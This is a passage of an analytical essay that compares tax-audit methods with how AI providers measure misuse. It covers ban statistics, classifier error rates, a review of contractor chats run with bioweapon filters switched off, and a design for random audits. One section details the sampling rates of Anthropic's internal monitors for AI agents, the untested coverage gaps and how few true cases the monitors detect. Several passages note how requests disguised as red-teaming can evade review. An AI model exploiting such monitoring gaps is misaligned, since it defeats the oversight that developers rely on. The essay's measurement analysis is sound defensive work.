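|---|---|---|
| Amending companies that matched the agency's figure exactly | 6% | 36% |
| Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, among companies that added any | $0.36 | $0.93 |

The agency's figure was too low for most companies, because many sales, such as cash sales to the public, leave no outside record. Companies that reported exactly that figure were therefore probably admitting only the sales the agency could prove.

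Companies that declared more revenue also declared 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar, so their taxable profit barely changed. One notice quoted in the paper told a company that it had declared $190,500 when the agency knew of $255,300, a discrepancy of $64,800. If this company had responded like the average company that added revenue, it would have declared about $60,000 more revenue but only about $2,400 more profit. Under Ecuador's rules, the extra tax would have been roughly $500. If it had declared the full discrepancy and no extra costs, the extra tax would have been almost $14,000.

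Some of the extra costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of returns reported lower costs than suppliers and customs had recorded. They explain this by modifying the standard model so that the agency becomes suspicious when profits look small relative to revenue. A company that wants to declare $100 of profit is then safer reporting $100 of revenue and no costs than $1 million of revenue and $999,900 of costs. When a notice forces the company to admit its revenue, it has a good reason to claim the genuine costs it had left out.

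The researchers still doubt that the companies were simply correcting careless returns. Originally, 28% of the notified companies had declared no revenue, and companies most often added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to check. The agency could separate real costs from invented ones only through full audits, which it had sent the emails to avoid.

### After an audit

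An audit can change what a person reports later, because real taxpayers have to guess the chance of detection. They may learn from the audit that the agency is watching, or that it doesn't notice much. The standard model leaves out this effect because it assumes that people already know the chance of detection.

Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, summarise a study of about 380,000 self-employed Americans. More than 3,000 had their 2014 return audited face to face, and almost 14,000 were audited by post. The IRS had mostly chosen these people because they looked risky, so simply comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk scores, and then compared how reported tax changed in each group.

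| Type of audit | Started before the next return was due in | Started after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 42% more tax (about $2,500) | 21% more (about $1,600) |
| By post | 3% less in the first year, 6% less in the second | 26% more (about $1,300) in the first year |

The early face-to-face figure is an average over two years. The falls after early postal audits are small, at $71 and $127, but similar patterns appeared for returns from 2010 to 2013, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one year. The researchers found that differences in the tax issues covered by early and late postal audits didn't explain the result, and they have no firm explanation for it. The weighting also can't rule out that the IRS acted on information about these taxpayers that the data do not include.

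Some taxpayers may not take a postal audit seriously. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been through one said they had never been audited. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because late postal audits raised reported tax considerably.

Beer and colleagues report that their earlier research on self-employed taxpayers found lower compliance after audits that detected no noncompliance. Honest taxpayers in this group may have had less income to report, but those who were cheating had learned that the auditor missed it. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied the share of undeclared income that an audit detects. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it, and the participants who had been relatively compliant reacted most.

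Other laboratory studies have found that people cheat more right after an audit of any kind. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second shell won't land where the first one did. One explanation is that people assume the agency won't choose them twice in a row, even when the odds haven't changed. A rival explanation is that they are trying to win back the money they lost in the audit. Resentment at the agency could also make them less willing to pay.

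These explanations imply different patterns of compliance. If people misjudge the odds, compliance should fall after any audit and then recover over time. If they want their money back, it should fall mainly after audits that cost them something. If they have learned that the auditor is easy to fool, it should fall after audits that missed something, and could stay low for years. The American study followed people for only two years after the audited return, which is too short to show whether the gains or losses in compliance last.

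### Taxpayers the IRS did not audit

Audits can also affect people who are never audited. They hear about audits from friends, the news or their tax preparer. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect nationwide in an IRS working paper, *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*.

The IRS halved its audit rate from 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014, but cut it much more for some kinds of taxpayer than for others. The researchers took the random audits for 2006 to 2015 and asked whether people misreported more when the IRS had recently audited fewer people like them. They used the audit rate from three years earlier, because audits take time and news of them spreads slowly. Their results for a rise of one percentage point in the audit rate were:

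| Type of item | Change in misreporting per return |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$36 |
| Pensions, interest and dividends | No clear change |
| Partnerships, certain corporations and capital gains | −$447 |
| Sole proprietors' income, rents and other income with few outside records | −$392 |
| Deductions and exemptions | +$95 |
| Tax credits | +$95 |

When audits were more common, people hid less income but overstated deductions and credits more. The researchers suspect that taxpayers moved their cheating to other parts of the return, as Ecuador's companies may have done. Even so, each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from people the IRS did not audit. Four earlier studies estimated the indirect revenue at 2 to 11 times the direct revenue.

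The size of the indirect effect is very uncertain. With a two-year delay instead of three, the estimate falls to about $3 per dollar. The estimate also varies by period, from $4 for 2006 to 2010 to more than $21 for 2011 to 2015, and the apparent shift into deductions reversed in the later years. The model uses past audit rates, which today's cheating can't have caused, but a common trend could still affect both. The recession, tax software and cuts to other IRS enforcement could have changed how people reported their income while audits were declining, and the model doesn't adjust for each year separately.

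The paper also counts only the misreporting that the random auditors found, with no correction for what they missed. If more audits had led some people to hide their income better, the researchers would have counted that as improved compliance.

### Deterrence, revenue and hidden evasion

An agency that sends out warnings may want to measure deterrence, raise money or estimate hidden evasion, and the best design depends on which. To measure deterrence, it should choose at random who gets the warning and vary the stated chance of an audit, as Denmark did. If it mainly wants to raise money, it should write to the taxpayers most likely to pay and tell them exactly what it knows. Ecuador did this but raised little because it didn't check the costs that taxpayers reported.

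To estimate hidden evasion, the agency has to measure the response in a random sample and scale it up to the population. Coleman multiplied the average response of $41 by the 1,792,000 Minnesotans with incomes below $100,000 to get $73 million. Using the balance owed at filing instead gives $91 million. He reached about $100 million by adding the subgroup that seemed to respond to the letter about honest taxpayers. The department's earlier estimate, based on random federal audits, was $300 million.

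Coleman suggests that $100 million may be a realistic estimate of what the state could recover through better voluntary compliance, because audit claims often shrink on appeal and some debts are uncollectible. That is useful for planning a budget, but it isn't an estimate of the tax people were evading. A response to a letter gives only a minimum for that:

tax hidden before the letter = tax people start declaring + tax they still hide

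The experiment measures only the first term on the right. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 taxpayers each evade $1,000. After a letter, 50 of them declare everything, 50 declare half, and 100 change nothing. The agency sees an extra $75,000 declared, although the group had been evading $200,000. It can't tell the 100 who ignored the letter from the 800 honest taxpayers, who also changed nothing. If 20 of those 100 evaders instead respond by hiding an extra $1,000 each, the increase falls to $55,000, even though total evasion before the letter was the same.

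Ecuador is a rare case in which the minimum can be compared with an amount of revenue that the agency already knew was missing. About one in eight of the companies that received the notice without a figure added any revenue, and those that did added about 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy. If their discrepancies were typical, the response revealed roughly 5 cents of each dollar that the agency knew was missing, and using it to estimate hidden revenue would have given a figure too low by a factor of about 20. Their discrepancies were probably smaller than average, which would make the true share even lower.

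Sampling error weakens the minimum further. Coleman's $73 million figure has a standard error of $43 million, so its 95% range includes zero. The $91 million figure has a standard error of $32 million, so its range starts at about $27 million. A cautious analyst could claim a minimum of no more than that $27 million, which is less than a tenth of the audit-based estimate.

The response can sometimes overstate hidden tax, so it is not always a minimum. A nervous but honest taxpayer might give up a legitimate deduction to avoid an argument, which would look like an evader admitting to evasion. Researchers also have to measure the response across the whole return. Ecuador's companies would have appeared to owe far more tax if the researchers had looked only at revenue. Publicity can make the estimate too low. The *St. Paul Pioneer Press* reported on Minnesota's letters two weeks after the department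 sent them, and some people in the control group may have read the story and become more careful, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

The minimum estimate of hidden income is least informative when people ignore a warning or respond by reporting less. Minnesota's high earners reported less after the warning, so their response gives no positive estimate of what they had been hiding, although other evidence suggests that top earners hide a great deal. A warning to AI users would be similarly uninformative about anyone confident of going unnoticed.

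An agency can try to raise the minimum by auditing people after they respond to the letter, as Minnesota began to do in 1995. In the example of the 1,000 taxpayers, $125,000 is still hidden after the letter. If auditors find half of that, the agency can add $62,500 to the $75,000 people declared, showing that they had been evading at least $137,500. Auditing the same people without a letter would have found $100,000 at the same detection rate. But the people who declare more after the letter may be the ones auditors would have caught anyway, as the standard model predicts. If auditors would have found all of the $75,000 without a letter, and can find only a fifth of the rest, both approaches uncover $100,000, so the letter adds nothing to the estimate.

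## What AI providers now measure and publish about misuse

AI providers mostly publish data on the misuse they caught, while tax agencies also publish estimates of the noncompliance they missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have run classifiers over large numbers of conversations to estimate how common certain kinds are, but the best-known of these estimates cover users who may come to harm, not users who break the rules.

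### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals alongside its count of banned accounts. They give a few more clues about the nearly eightfold rise in bans, which Anthropic does not explain on its page. The first column below comes from Anthropic's January 2026 page, and the second from the July update. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
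|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed, which is weak evidence that the rise did not come mostly from a few operators opening accounts in bulk. Someone who loses one of a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, so bans on many such accounts should have lowered the share. The evidence is weak because an operator who can automate sign-ups can probably automate appeals too.

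The success rate of appeals tripled, which may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to reverse its decisions. Wrongful bans probably don't explain most of the increase in bans. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of the later total of 11.4 million. If the people who did not appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, or about an eighth of the increase. The 1.2 million estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it assumes that Anthropic recognises its mistakes when somebody points them out.

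The number of bans could also have risen because Anthropic began banning users it would previously have warned or suspended. Anthropic doesn't publish how many users it warns or suspends.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because they separate cases by how the company found them. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects abuse images not yet catalogued. A better classifier could increase the second number but not the first, so outsiders can rule it out as an explanation for a rise in hash matches. Providers could also break down their bans by detection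 method and by the rule the user broke.

Even here, comparisons over time are difficult. Anthropic's total appears to have tripled from the 5,005 it gave for the second half of 2025, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the earlier one counts "pieces of content" and the later one counts reports.

### Case reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report on disrupted operations gives some idea of how selective such reports are. It has 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on hacking, and four on scams and fraud. Scams are presumably much more common than state espionage, but most are not very new.

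The report's overview explains how Anthropic chose the cases but not how its investigators first learned of them. That matters because a case that began with a classifier alert shows what the company's monitoring can detect, while one that began with a tip from a victim or another company may show what it missed. If outsiders reported 20 operations to a provider that had already detected 12 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, at least for the sort of operation that outsiders notice.

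The cases are better evidence of how poorly a count of accounts can measure harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a single government authority in North Africa. A random sample of accounts would almost certainly miss this group. If the sample did include one of the group's accounts, that account would count the same as one used to write a fake product review.

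Another case shows that misuse can take place in an innocent customer's account. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective broke into companies and stole their keys to AI services. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attackers' requests would have appeared in the provider's logs under the name of the company that owned the key. An auditor who sampled that account would have had to separate the criminals' requests from the company's own, and banning the account would have cut off one of the victims.

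Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The safeguards may well have worked, but the company would also have found nothing if the attackers were skilled enough to go unnoticed. Its case reports can't be used to tell which happened because they include no estimate of the share of misuse it detects. OpenAI also publishes case reports, which can't provide a misuse rate for the same reason.

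### Estimates from samples of conversations

To estimate how common a problem is, a provider has to examine conversations whether or not they look suspicious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values.

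According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the conversations came from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out purely technical ones, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales. It rated reality distortion as "severe", for example, if a user with vague symptoms suspected a rare disease and Claude confirmed it without caveat. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels.

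| Type of distortion | Mild | Severe | Severe cases implied in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

(The last column assumes that the rates apply to all 1.5 million conversations.)

With so many conversations, sampling error is small. Even the 250 cases in the last row have a 95% range of only about 12% either way. Errors by the classifier matter much more, and they depend on two properties. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes. If the true rate is *r*, then:

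observed rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

If the classifier for severe action distortion had a specificity of 99.99%, it would wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 10,000. In 1.5 million conversations, it would produce about 150 false alarms, equal to 60% of the 250 severe cases. The same error rate would have a negligible effect on the count of mild cases. To be confident that the specificity is at least 99.99%, researchers would have to hand-label about 30,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier had flagged none of them.

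The study's researchers also rated how far users treated Claude as an authority. Severe cases (about 1 in 3,800) were more common than moderate ones (about 1 in 8,500), whereas for every other pattern severe cases were the rarest. Perhaps users who go beyond treating Claude as a mentor tend to go as far as calling it "Master", but the classifier may also have been poor at recognising moderate cases.

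The study found that disempowerment potential had increased between late 2024 and late 2025, though this result is much weaker. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of rated conversations may have changed. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations in the first year, of which 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 10 are disempowering. If the model improves and those complaints fall to 100, the disempowering share rises from 1% to 1.7%, although there are still 10 such conversations. A provider with such limited retention also can't check a trend by running a new classifier on an old random sample, unless it decided in advance to keep that sample.

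None of this measures misuse. Asking Claude whether to leave a partner breaks no rule, and a scammer's conversation could rate "none" on all three scales. The people in the study also had no reason to hide what the researchers were looking for. They rated potentially disempowering conversations more positively than average, at least before they had acted on the advice. Some people committing fraud would have tried to make their requests look innocent, so a fraud classifier run on the same 1.5 million conversations would probably have lower sensitivity, and that sensitivity would certainly be harder to establish.

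OpenAI's October 2025 figures on mental distress have the same limitation. It published them when it described its work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies. Besides the estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional dependence, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people, and the estimate for psychosis or mania at 560,000, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

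OpenAI cautions that the numbers are rough and that the categories overlap. Depending on the overlap, between 1.2 million and 3 million people fall into at least one of the three groups. False alarms add more uncertainty because a single flagged message is enough to count a user. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.05% of users each week. That would be 400,000 people, equal to most of the 560,000 who appear to show signs of psychosis or mania. A provider therefore needs a classifier with a far lower false-alarm rate to estimate the share of users who misuse its service than to estimate the share of messages that involve misuse.

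OpenAI also reported that its changes to the model had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. This figure measures how ChatGPT behaves, and it could improve this much without any change in the number of people in distress. Similarly, for misuse, the number of people who ask for forbidden help and the number who get it can change independently.

### Views of forbidden content on social media

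The closest existing practice to a random audit of AI use comes from social media. Meta and YouTube estimate the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. They sample views or viewed content, have reviewers check the sample against the rules, and extrapolate from the results. If reviewers checked 100,000 randomly chosen views and found that 120 were of rule-breaking content, the estimate would be 0.12%.

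Sampling views has two advantages over sampling posts or accounts. It gives more weight to what more people saw, since a video with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a video with one. It also measures what moderation failed to stop. A video that the company removes before anybody watches it can't enter the sample, so when moderation improves, the estimate tends to fall, while the number of removals would probably rise.

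An AI provider could similarly estimate the share of its models' responses that give forbidden help. Suppose users make 1,000 requests for malware in a month. The model refuses 900, a classifier blocks another 60, and 40 succeed. If the provider improves the classifier so that it blocks 90, only 10 succeed, though users are trying just as often. A provider that published both the number of attempts and the number that succeeded would give a much clearer picture of misuse than one that published the number of accounts it banned.

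The comparison with social media is imperfect. A reviewer can usually tell whether a sampled video breaks a rule by watching it, but often can't tell whether an AI conversation does by reading the log. Views are also a reasonable measure of exposure to a harmful video, but an AI conversation usually has one reader, who may be the wrongdoer and not a victim. A social media company's estimate, like a tax agency's detectable gap, includes only the violations that its reviewers recognise.

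### A review of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a gap in the company's defences against biological weapons. Anthropic had to search a very large body of past traffic for misuse that it had not been monitoring. Of all this evidence, the review is probably the closest to an audit.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic began running classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought suspicious conversations to a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people,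 but often not well enough to keep out someone seeking help with a weapon.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Anthropic then sorted them by origin:

| Origin of the transcript | Number | Staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
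| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Neither of these | 62 | All 62 |

(Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.)

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

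This is good evidence for the 62 transcripts, since staff read every one, but weaker evidence for the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of those had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. A careful wrongdoer would also most want their requests to be among these transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired a threat actor before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. A small team could perhaps have read the other 348 transcripts in a few days, though they might not have been able to tell a good red-teamer from a real threat.

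The review provides much less evidence about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. The Next Web's account of the review mentions no sample of these, and no test of how often the model recognises dangerous requests. The result depends heavily on that rate. If the model had a 90% chance of flagging each dangerous transcript, it would miss two out of two only 1% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were hardly any. If it had a 10% chance, it would miss all 28 out of 28 about 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that it misses transcripts independently. If the model reliably fails to recognise one disguise, it could miss any number of transcripts that use it.

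The screening also covered only the human side of the conversations. A contractor could have asked a series of questions that each looked like ordinary biology and received a dangerous answer to one of them. This makes the search less sensitive, though the blocking classifiers might have missed such an exchange too.

Even if Anthropic had read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing dangerous, the 95% upper limit would still have been about three in 10,000, or 40,000 dangerous exchanges out of 133 million. A test with seeded cases would have been more informative. In such a test, testers mix cases known to contain a violation with real ones and count how many of the known violations the model finds. This would have given an estimate of the model's sensitivity, at least for the kinds of request the testers had thought of.

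The incident is also an example of incomplete coverage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised the report's risk assessment from "very low" to "low". If Anthropic had randomly audited the traffic its safety systems were logging in February, the sample could not have included any of the 133 million exchanges, and the results would not have revealed the omission. Anthropic now considers it more likely that it has other unknown gaps of this kind.

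A second incident on the same platforms was discovered only because of an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used for unassigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the incident, but the key had been usable for several weeks by then.

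### Sampling rates and detection in Anthropic's internal monitoring

The same risk report describes how Anthropic monitors AI agents working inside the company, which is closer to how tax agencies sample. The monitors look for misbehaviour by the models, not by people, so this doesn't measure misuse either. But Anthropic gives the rates at which it samples different kinds of traffic, and an idea of how many true cases the process misses.

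*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), summarises the design of Anthropic's monitoring. One monitor checks 25% of the traffic from common coding tools in which an agent might take a consequential action. The rate is 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of an agent using tools. Anthropic also samples 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. These groups resemble the strata in a tax audit. If the selection within each is random, one bad action found at the 25% rate represents four, and one found at the 0.2% rate represents 500. Some traffic has no chance of selection, so an estimate would leave it out.

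A second stage filters the cases that the monitors flag, and staff read about 50 cases a week. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, and without it 50 readings a week would be far too few. In two of the company's tests, however, it also rejected most of the true cases. If the first stage catches 80% of bad actions and the filter keeps 40% of those, the process detects 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of bad actions, and the number of confirmed cases has to be multiplied by about three to estimate the total. A filter like this may suit a team that mainly wants to find some serious cases each week. To estimate a rate, it would be better for staff to also read a random sample of the cases that the filter rejected.

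## Designing a random audit of AI use

No AI provider appears to have published a random audit of how people use its models. Tax agencies and social media companies already carry out most of the steps such an audit would need, but a few would be new, and nobody seems to have tried the whole design on AI misuse.

### The rule and the unit

The provider should first write down a single rule, narrow enough that two reviewers would usually agree on whether an account had broken it. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, takes a similar approach when it estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. It measures each policy separately, using instructions that its policy experts have reviewed (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

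The choice of rule can change the result a great deal, as happened with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, Grok was making images at users' request and posting them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 of them, according to a *New York Times* article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The *Times* itself and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used different rules, and covered slightly different days:

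| Source | Rule | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised image of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Person in minimal clothing | 53% |
| *New York Times* | Sexualised image of a woman | About 40% |

The campaign group's sample also gave a usable estimate of a much rarer kind of image. It contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, that is about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The group also used AI to help classify the images, and if it wrongly put one image in 1,000 into this category, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Outsiders could make this estimate only because the images were public and the violation was visible in them. Most AI misuse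 is private and harder to recognise.

Once it has a rule, the provider should draw accounts at random and examine all of each account's activity over a fixed period, such as three months. This step is mostly new. Social media companies sample single posts or views, and Dobi and colleagues leave sampling users first to future work. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations because of privacy restrictions. A single conversation is often too little to judge misuse, because a harmful project can run over many. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built test cases by dividing harmful goals into three to 13 requests, none of which achieves the goal alone. The median was seven, so a reviewer who saw one random request from a typical case would have very little evidence of the goal.

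Some accounts, such as a company's account with 100,000 conversations, are too large to read in full. If reviewers read 200 of these conversations at random, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one violation when 1% of the conversations break the rule, but only an 18% chance when 0.1% do. Unless the estimate allows for violations that reviewers miss, large accounts will look more compliant than they are.

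The provider also has to allow for people who hold several accounts, because an operator with 100 accounts is about 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an operator with one. If the provider can link the accounts, such as by a shared payment card, it can count each as a hundredth of an operator and estimate the number of operators as well as accounts. Survey statisticians routinely make this correction for people who appear on a list more than once. The correction doesn't work for operators whose accounts the provider can't link.

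### Sorting accounts by risk

The provider should then sort the accounts into strata using its classifier's risk scores and audit a random sample from each. The IRS, Pinterest and Facebook all use risk scores in a similar way, so only the application to AI accounts is new. Suppose a provider has about 50 million accounts and gets these results:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
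| Accounts | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Accounts in the audit | 2,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Violators found | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Accounts that each audited account represents | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| Estimated violators | 2,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 95% range | 1,840–2,160 | 370–660 | 0–1,500 |

A tax agency's weighting method gives an estimate of 2,500 violators, or about five per 100,000 accounts. The range for the three groups combined is roughly 2,300 to 4,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where the audit found no violators. Finding one there would have added 500 to the estimate.

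Any misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise would be among the low-risk accounts, so auditing them is useful even though auditing 100,000 of them turned up nothing. Skipping them would shrink the range to about 2,300 to 2,700, but that range would cover only accounts that the classifier already found suspicious.

The standard rule for dividing up audits gives each group a share proportional to its size multiplied by its variability. In the earlier tax example, high-income returns got 34% of the audits although they were only 1% of all returns. For AI accounts, the same rule would give about 89% of the audits to the low-risk group, even if only one in 100,000 of its accounts were misusing AI, because the group is so large.

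Sorting by risk is still worthwhile. A simple random sample of 152,000 accounts would contain only seven or eight of the 2,500 violators. If it contained eight, the range would be about 1,100 to 5,200, more than twice as wide as with sorting.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of this design. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. In production, this raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample six- to elevenfold. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate emphasis on the risk score narrowed the range by about 46%, but extreme emphasis made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate emphasis did, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then had very large weights.

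The score should affect which accounts the provider examines, but not the verdict. The groups should also cover every account. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of grievances in online posts, scores sentences with a word list, then checks one sample of those scoring at least 0.30 and another of those scoring at most 0.05. The low-scoring sample measures what the word list misses, but neither group includes sentences scoring between the cut-offs, so the study takes its overall rate from a separate random sample.

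### How large a sample rare violations need

If a share *r* of accounts break the rule, the chance that *n* random accounts include no violator is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *r* is about 3. Therefore:

accounts needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one violator ≈ 3 / *r*

Drawing one violator is not enough to estimate a rate. That takes about 100 violators if the provider wants a sampling error of no more than 20% either way:

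| True rate | Accounts for a 95% chance of one violator | Accounts for about 100 violators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the number of violators in the low-risk group. If reviewers find no violators in a random sample of 100,000 accounts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000, or 1,500 accounts among 50 million. That assumes the reviewers recognise every violator they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 3,000.

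Facebook has had to estimate rates this low. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes policies that only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 breaks. Reviewers could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days they found no violations. Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty, draws repeated samples from the labelled items. On such a day, every sample would give a rate of exactly zero because the labelled items contain no violations.

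Facebook instead pooled up to 30 days of labels, grouped the items by classifier score, and reported an upper limit that the true rate had only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. The simpler of its two methods starts as if reviewers had already seen one violation and one innocent item. If 30,000 labels spread in proportion to traffic include no violations, the method still estimates a rate of about one in 30,000 because it counts the imaginary violation. This is acceptable in a cautious upper limit but would be a poor best guess if the true rate were one in 100,000.

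Upper limits are also a bad way to follow a trend. If a provider finds no violators in 100,000 accounts one year and none in 200,000 the next, the limit falls by half, even if users behaved as before.

### Reading the accounts

Reviewers should examine every account in the sample with equal care, whatever its score, as British tax staff do with random cases. At half an hour each, the 152,000 accounts in the example would take 76,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person, so an AI model would have to do the first reading.

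Pinterest already uses AI models to label its samples, which has cut the cost of labeling more than tenfold. Before relying on a model for a new policy, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. It then keeps sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. An AI provider could copy these checks, but nobody has shown that a model can reliably judge three months of one account's activity, which is much harder than judging an image.

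### Correcting for false alarms

When misuse is rare, the innocent accounts that an AI reviewer flags by mistake can easily outnumber the real violators. The standard remedy is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*r* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this method for AI models that grade other models' answers. Applying it to misuse is straightforward in principle but difficult in practice, because the provider has to know the specificity extremely precisely.

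Suppose that 10 out of one million accounts break the rule, a rate of 1 in 100,000. The AI reviewer has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. The formula recovers the true rate if the provider knows both figures exactly. The last column below shows what happens when the provider assumes a specificity of 99.9% and is off by a hundredth of a percentage point:

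| Actual specificity | Innocent accounts flagged | All accounts flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | 1,100 | 1,109 | 12 per 100,000 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 1,009 | 1 per 100,000 |
| 99.91% | 900 | 909 | −10 per 100,000 |

The number of flags could also easily vary by 60 in either direction by chance, which is far more than the nine real violators.

Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate, which shows where the uncertainty comes from:

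variance of *r* = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − *r*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) / *m*₀ + *r*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) / *m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* accounts, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ accounts known to be innocent, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known violators. When *r* is tiny, the specificity term has nearly its full weight and the sensitivity term is close to zero. A provider should therefore test the AI reviewer on many more innocent accounts than guilty ones. But to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within half an account per 100,000, staff would have to label about 150 million innocent accounts.

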